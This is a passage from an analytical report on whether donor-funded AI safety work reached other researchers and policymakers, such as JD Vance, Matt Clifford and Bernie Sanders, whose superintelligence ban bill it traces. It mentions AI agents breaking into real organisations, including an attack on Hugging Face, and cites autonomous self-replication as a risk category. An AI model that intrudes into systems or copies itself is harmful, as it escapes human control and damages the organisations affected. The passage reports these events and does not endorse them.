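| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Ethics researchers were more likely to be connected within five steps to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5 percent of pairs made up of one ethics and one safety researcher would have been connected within five steps, more than in the real network. There is therefore some separation, but much of the pattern comes from how closely safety researchers are connected to one another. Roytburg and Miller also stress that 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps ran through the best-connected 1 percent of authors. The figure was 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole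 network.

A gap between safety and ethics researchers is different from a gap between effective altruists and everyone else. The study counts robustness research as safety, and many of the people doing it have no connection to the effective altruist or rationalist communities. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where an inward-looking group would mostly talk. Ethics researchers are also unusual outsiders, because many of them know the argument about extinction well and reject it as a distraction.

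Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because a citation can express anything from admiration to contempt. That hardly matters for measuring exposure, since even a hostile citation shows that an outsider came across the work. A better test of the critics' claim would count citations to papers and forum posts that existential-risk donors paid for, leaving out citations by the authors' colleagues and by other funded groups. It would also need to compare the result with that for another specialty of similar age, because researchers in any young field mostly cite one another.

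## Policymakers, and whether funded outreach reached them

Interviews, speeches and bills show that funded work has reached several politicians directly, though they rarely show how much difference it made. Citation counts and audience figures would not reveal this kind of reach, such as a vice-president reading one report.

### JD Vance and *AI 2027*

The clearest case is the US vice-president, JD Vance. In the *New York Times* interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) asked him how much he worried about AI. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said, adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast. He didn't name the paper, but Douthat's previous guest, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), was Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027* less than two months before.

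Existential-risk donors support the AI Futures Project, which wrote the paper Vance said he had read. This is about the strongest evidence available that funded outreach exposed a policymaker to something he would not otherwise have read. But it rests on Vance's word, and he mentioned nothing from the paper that would show how closely he had read it.

Vance gave no sign that *AI 2027* had persuaded him. He expected AI to change jobs more than destroy them, as cash machines had done with bank tellers, and was more worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and about AI making bank accounts insecure. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Donors could take some comfort that he didn't rule out a pause, but his answer can't be traced to the scenario, because fear of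 falling behind China was a common argument in Washington well before it was published.

By September 2026 Vance was getting his information about AI risk from a company chief, Dario Amodei. He told the All-In podcast that he had read everything Amodei had said over the previous couple of weeks (NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*). He advised the companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," but he didn't want the government to make them. At the end of that month he said that AI taking over nuclear weapons and sending out killer robots was "just not gonna happen", and named hacking as the most obvious danger so far (IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*). He could reject that scenario and still accept a subtler argument about losing control, but his main concerns in a speech at Samford University in Alabama, which CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026) reported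 in December, were inequality and free speech.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, published in November 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claims that the scenario had much more influence. He writes that its talking points had resonated in Washington and that national policy rested on its premise that AGI was imminent. He thinks this hurt the country and helped OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe the premise. His evidence is mostly his own impression, and he also says that the White House takes its cues from popular podcasts, most of which existential-risk donors don't control. He does report that when Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Krishnan had certainly heard of the scenario, but this experience may make him less receptive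 to the next warning.

### Matt Clifford in Beijing

Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, helped his government prepare for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* quotes a podcast interview in which he recalled that people he met in China wanted to discuss almost the same categories of risk that appear in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. The Beijing Academy of AI gave him a presentation that covered autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

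Lightcone presents this as a promising sign of LessWrong's influence, but Clifford said he didn't know enough about the history of the discussion to judge "how much of that is causal". He mentioned a lot of "track II" dialogue on AI safety (unofficial talks between experts from different countries), which could have brought the categories to Beijing. Chinese researchers could also have found the categories in papers by Western AI companies.

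"Autonomous replication" is better evidence than "CBRN" because it is more distinctive. Armed forces and emergency services were using "CBRN" before LessWrong existed, so anyone who thinks about mass-casualty weapons might use it. The remark is better evidence about Clifford than about the Beijing Academy, because he could notice the resemblance only if he already knew what a typical forum post looked like. The forums had therefore reached at least one person advising the British government.

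Lightcone also mentions in its appeal that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered a question about her "p(doom)", an expression Lightcone traces to LessWrong comments. This shows the expression had spread far. But it was the questioner who used it, and Khan could have learned it from the news.

### Advocates inside government

Donors also try to reach governments through their staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Coefficient Giving has funded, places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. A placement may put someone who knows the alignment argument in daily contact with colleagues who don't. But the number of placements doesn't show whether anyone took the specialists' advice, and some specialists may have no particular view about extinction.

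Laws are more informative. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, safety advocates inside regulatory bodies championed the red-teaming and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. The article also credits this "inside game" with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and with Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading companies to test their models. The advocates came from the AI safety field, but most of the legislators who voted for the EU's act presumably did not, so ideas from the field led outsiders to act. Those legislators may not have thought about extinction at all, since people who care only about fraud or discrimination also want companies to test their models and publish the results.

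### Bernie Sanders and the ban on superintelligence

In February 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, Transformer reported. Seven months later he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. The meeting may have led to the bill, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity" (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.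 It has little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, but Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027 (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

MIRI may not deserve the credit, because Sanders could have heard about the danger from many other people. ChatGPT made AI a subject politicians had to think about. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, have warned about extinction since 2023, as have several heads of AI companies. In 2026, AI agents began breaking into real organisations. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) traces September's political argument to the attack on Hugging Face, warnings from AI experts, and an essay in which Amodei called for slower development. By mid-September, Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026) described talk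 of existential risk as mainstream.

Other politicians reached the same position with no visible help from a funded group. In November, responding to a post by Meta's chief AI officer, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. She asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress acted (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

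These other causes are partly products of the same philanthropy, however. Some company leaders learned the argument from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, so a senator who quotes a worried executive may be hearing it second-hand. Credit therefore can't be divided neatly between donors and everyone else. Researchers can still investigate whether funded groups directly influenced a particular politician by looking at when the politician's position changed, whether the politician's wording matches the groups', whom the politician credits, and whether they had any contact.

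On 20 February 2026, Sanders spoke to more than 1,000 people at Stanford, where he condemned the use of AI to make billionaires richer and called for protections for workers, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality* (2026). In April he hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. If his emphasis changed between the two events, the attack on Hugging Face can't be the reason, because it happened in July. The timing of his visit to MIRI fits much better. But Sanders had already appeared with Hinton at Georgetown University in November 2025, and he is unlikely to have gone to MIRI's offices if he thought extinction was nonsense, so the visit may have been a result of his concern rather than its cause. The Stanford speech on inequality is also poor evidence that he wasn't yet worried about anything else.

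Sanders's proposed remedy is a better clue to his influences than his vocabulary. He wants a permanent ban and would have the US government work with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere. This is much closer to the international halt that MIRI advocates than to anything the AI companies have proposed. Amodei, for example, wanted development to slow down. "Superintelligence" was the title of Bostrom's book, but by 2026 AI companies and the White House were using the word too. "Disempowerment" seems more telling because AI Impacts uses it in its surveys and few politicians talk that way, but OpenAI also warned of the disempowerment of humanity in 2023, when it announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence.

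**His own account.** Sanders has often said whose warnings he takes seriously:

| Occasion in 2026 | People and events he cited |
| --- | --- |
| April, panel on the existential threat of AI | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; the 2023 statement on extinction |
| 3 September, announcement of the ban | Leaders of the AI companies; the attack on Hugging Face |
| October, essay in *The Atlantic* | Altman, Amodei, Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, the pope, opinion polls |
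| 2 December, Senate speech | Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Musk; breaches by AI agents |

These come from Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Sanders does not name Yudkowsky, Soares or MIRI in any of them.

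Sanders's silence about Soares is only weak evidence against the claim that MIRI persuaded him, because politicians cite the people most likely to persuade their audience. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, and an executive who calls his own product dangerous is speaking against his own interest. Few senators have heard of Soares, so Sanders would have had good reason to quote Hinton even if Soares had convinced him.

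The Center for AI Safety, which Coefficient Giving has funded, wrote and published the 2023 statement. Whether or not he knew about the funding, Sanders was using a grantee's work when he told his audience that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a warning about extinction.

The evidence of contact is strong. Besides meeting Yudkowsky and Soares, Sanders appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Ladish as part of a drive to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilisation, which also sponsors social media posts. The April panel included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, the Montreal professor who had urged safety researchers to publish at conferences. Krueger wrote in *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders* that hearing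 the senator speak loudly and clearly about human extinction had vindicated his faith in principled politicians. Opponents noticed the same connections, and in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) called the panel the latest stop on Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

Funded groups reached Sanders, and he accepted their conclusion and acted on it. They probably did not give him the idea, since Hinton could have done so before February. Their most plausible contribution was to help turn a general worry into a specific demand, and to supply speakers and a quotable statement. Without them, he might well have proposed a pause, particularly after July. He seems less likely to have proposed a permanent worldwide ban, although nobody outside his office can know.

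### Expert credibility or a constituency

Sanders's bill is also relevant to a dispute within the field over whether to seek a mass audience. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks this would be a mistake. He argues that AI safety's greatest assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. To grow, the movement would have to include people who care about data centres, children or jobs, and their demands could push existential risk out of any law that passed. He also expects a movement to propose bad policies and to associate serious organisations with protesters who look like cranks.

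Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, shares some of these fears. He told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would swamp an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave the example of the argument over how much water data centres use, in which the two sides can't agree on the facts.

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, calls Leicht's view a kind of "anti-politics". He says that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, that the organised groups that take part will decide what is in it, and that legislators will leave out the safety community's concerns if it doesn't bring voters. The industry is already taking part through Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, which claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy thinks that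 experts without allies can't match that power, and that protests about jobs, surveillance and children are aimed at the same unaccountable companies that worry people who fear extinction.

John Sherman, the video producer turned advocate, agrees. His main concern is extinction, but he is willing to approach the subject by "side roads", starting with whatever already bothers people about AI. He wants ordinary people to explain the danger in their own communities, because they will be more convincing than strangers who speak a different language. He told Transformer that safety advocates who refuse to do this are stuck.

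Sherman's own career also supports Leicht's side. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language and had meant to describe how the public would react once it understood the risk. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat group of the PauseAI campaign, which condemned the attack. Ford replies in the same article that decades of alarming messages about climate change did not produce as much violence as one might expect, and that organised politics gives angry people something better to do.

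Events in the autumn of 2026 support parts of both arguments. Leicht feared that a populist campaign would drop existential risk, but Sanders hasn't so far. His December speech covered jobs, privacy, children and data centres, but he said the future of the human race was an even bigger worry. But when Trump rejected calls for guardrails in September, he also denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Amodei and people who oppose a data centre near their homes want very different things, and Leicht predicted that a broad movement would blur such distinctions. Voters' main complaints before the midterm elections were also about data centres, jobs and education.

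The two strategies depend on each other more than either side usually admits. Sanders is probably the most prominent populist in the Senate, yet he told his colleagues in December that he was not an expert on AI and that they should listen to the experts instead of him. A campaign like his needs credible scientists to quote, and Leicht's experts need somebody to make legislators pay attention.

### A small audience by choice

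Many people in AI safety avoided public outreach because they thought a few decision-makers mattered more. By that standard, Vance's reading of *AI 2027* would have mattered just as much if few others had read it, although its popularity may be why he came across it.

Critics who call the field insular are therefore often describing a strategy, and should ask whether it worked. Private meetings leave few records, so neither donors who claim a briefing changed an official's mind nor critics who doubt it can usually prove their case. Reaching officials also doesn't guarantee their trust. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", and that people in Silicon Valley place effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren.

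Policies won by persuading officials can also be reversed when those officials leave office. Biden's executive order on AI was among the biggest successes of this approach, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office in 2025. The EU has since delayed parts of its AI Act. A mass movement might not have prevented either change, but few voters knew enough about the rules to object.
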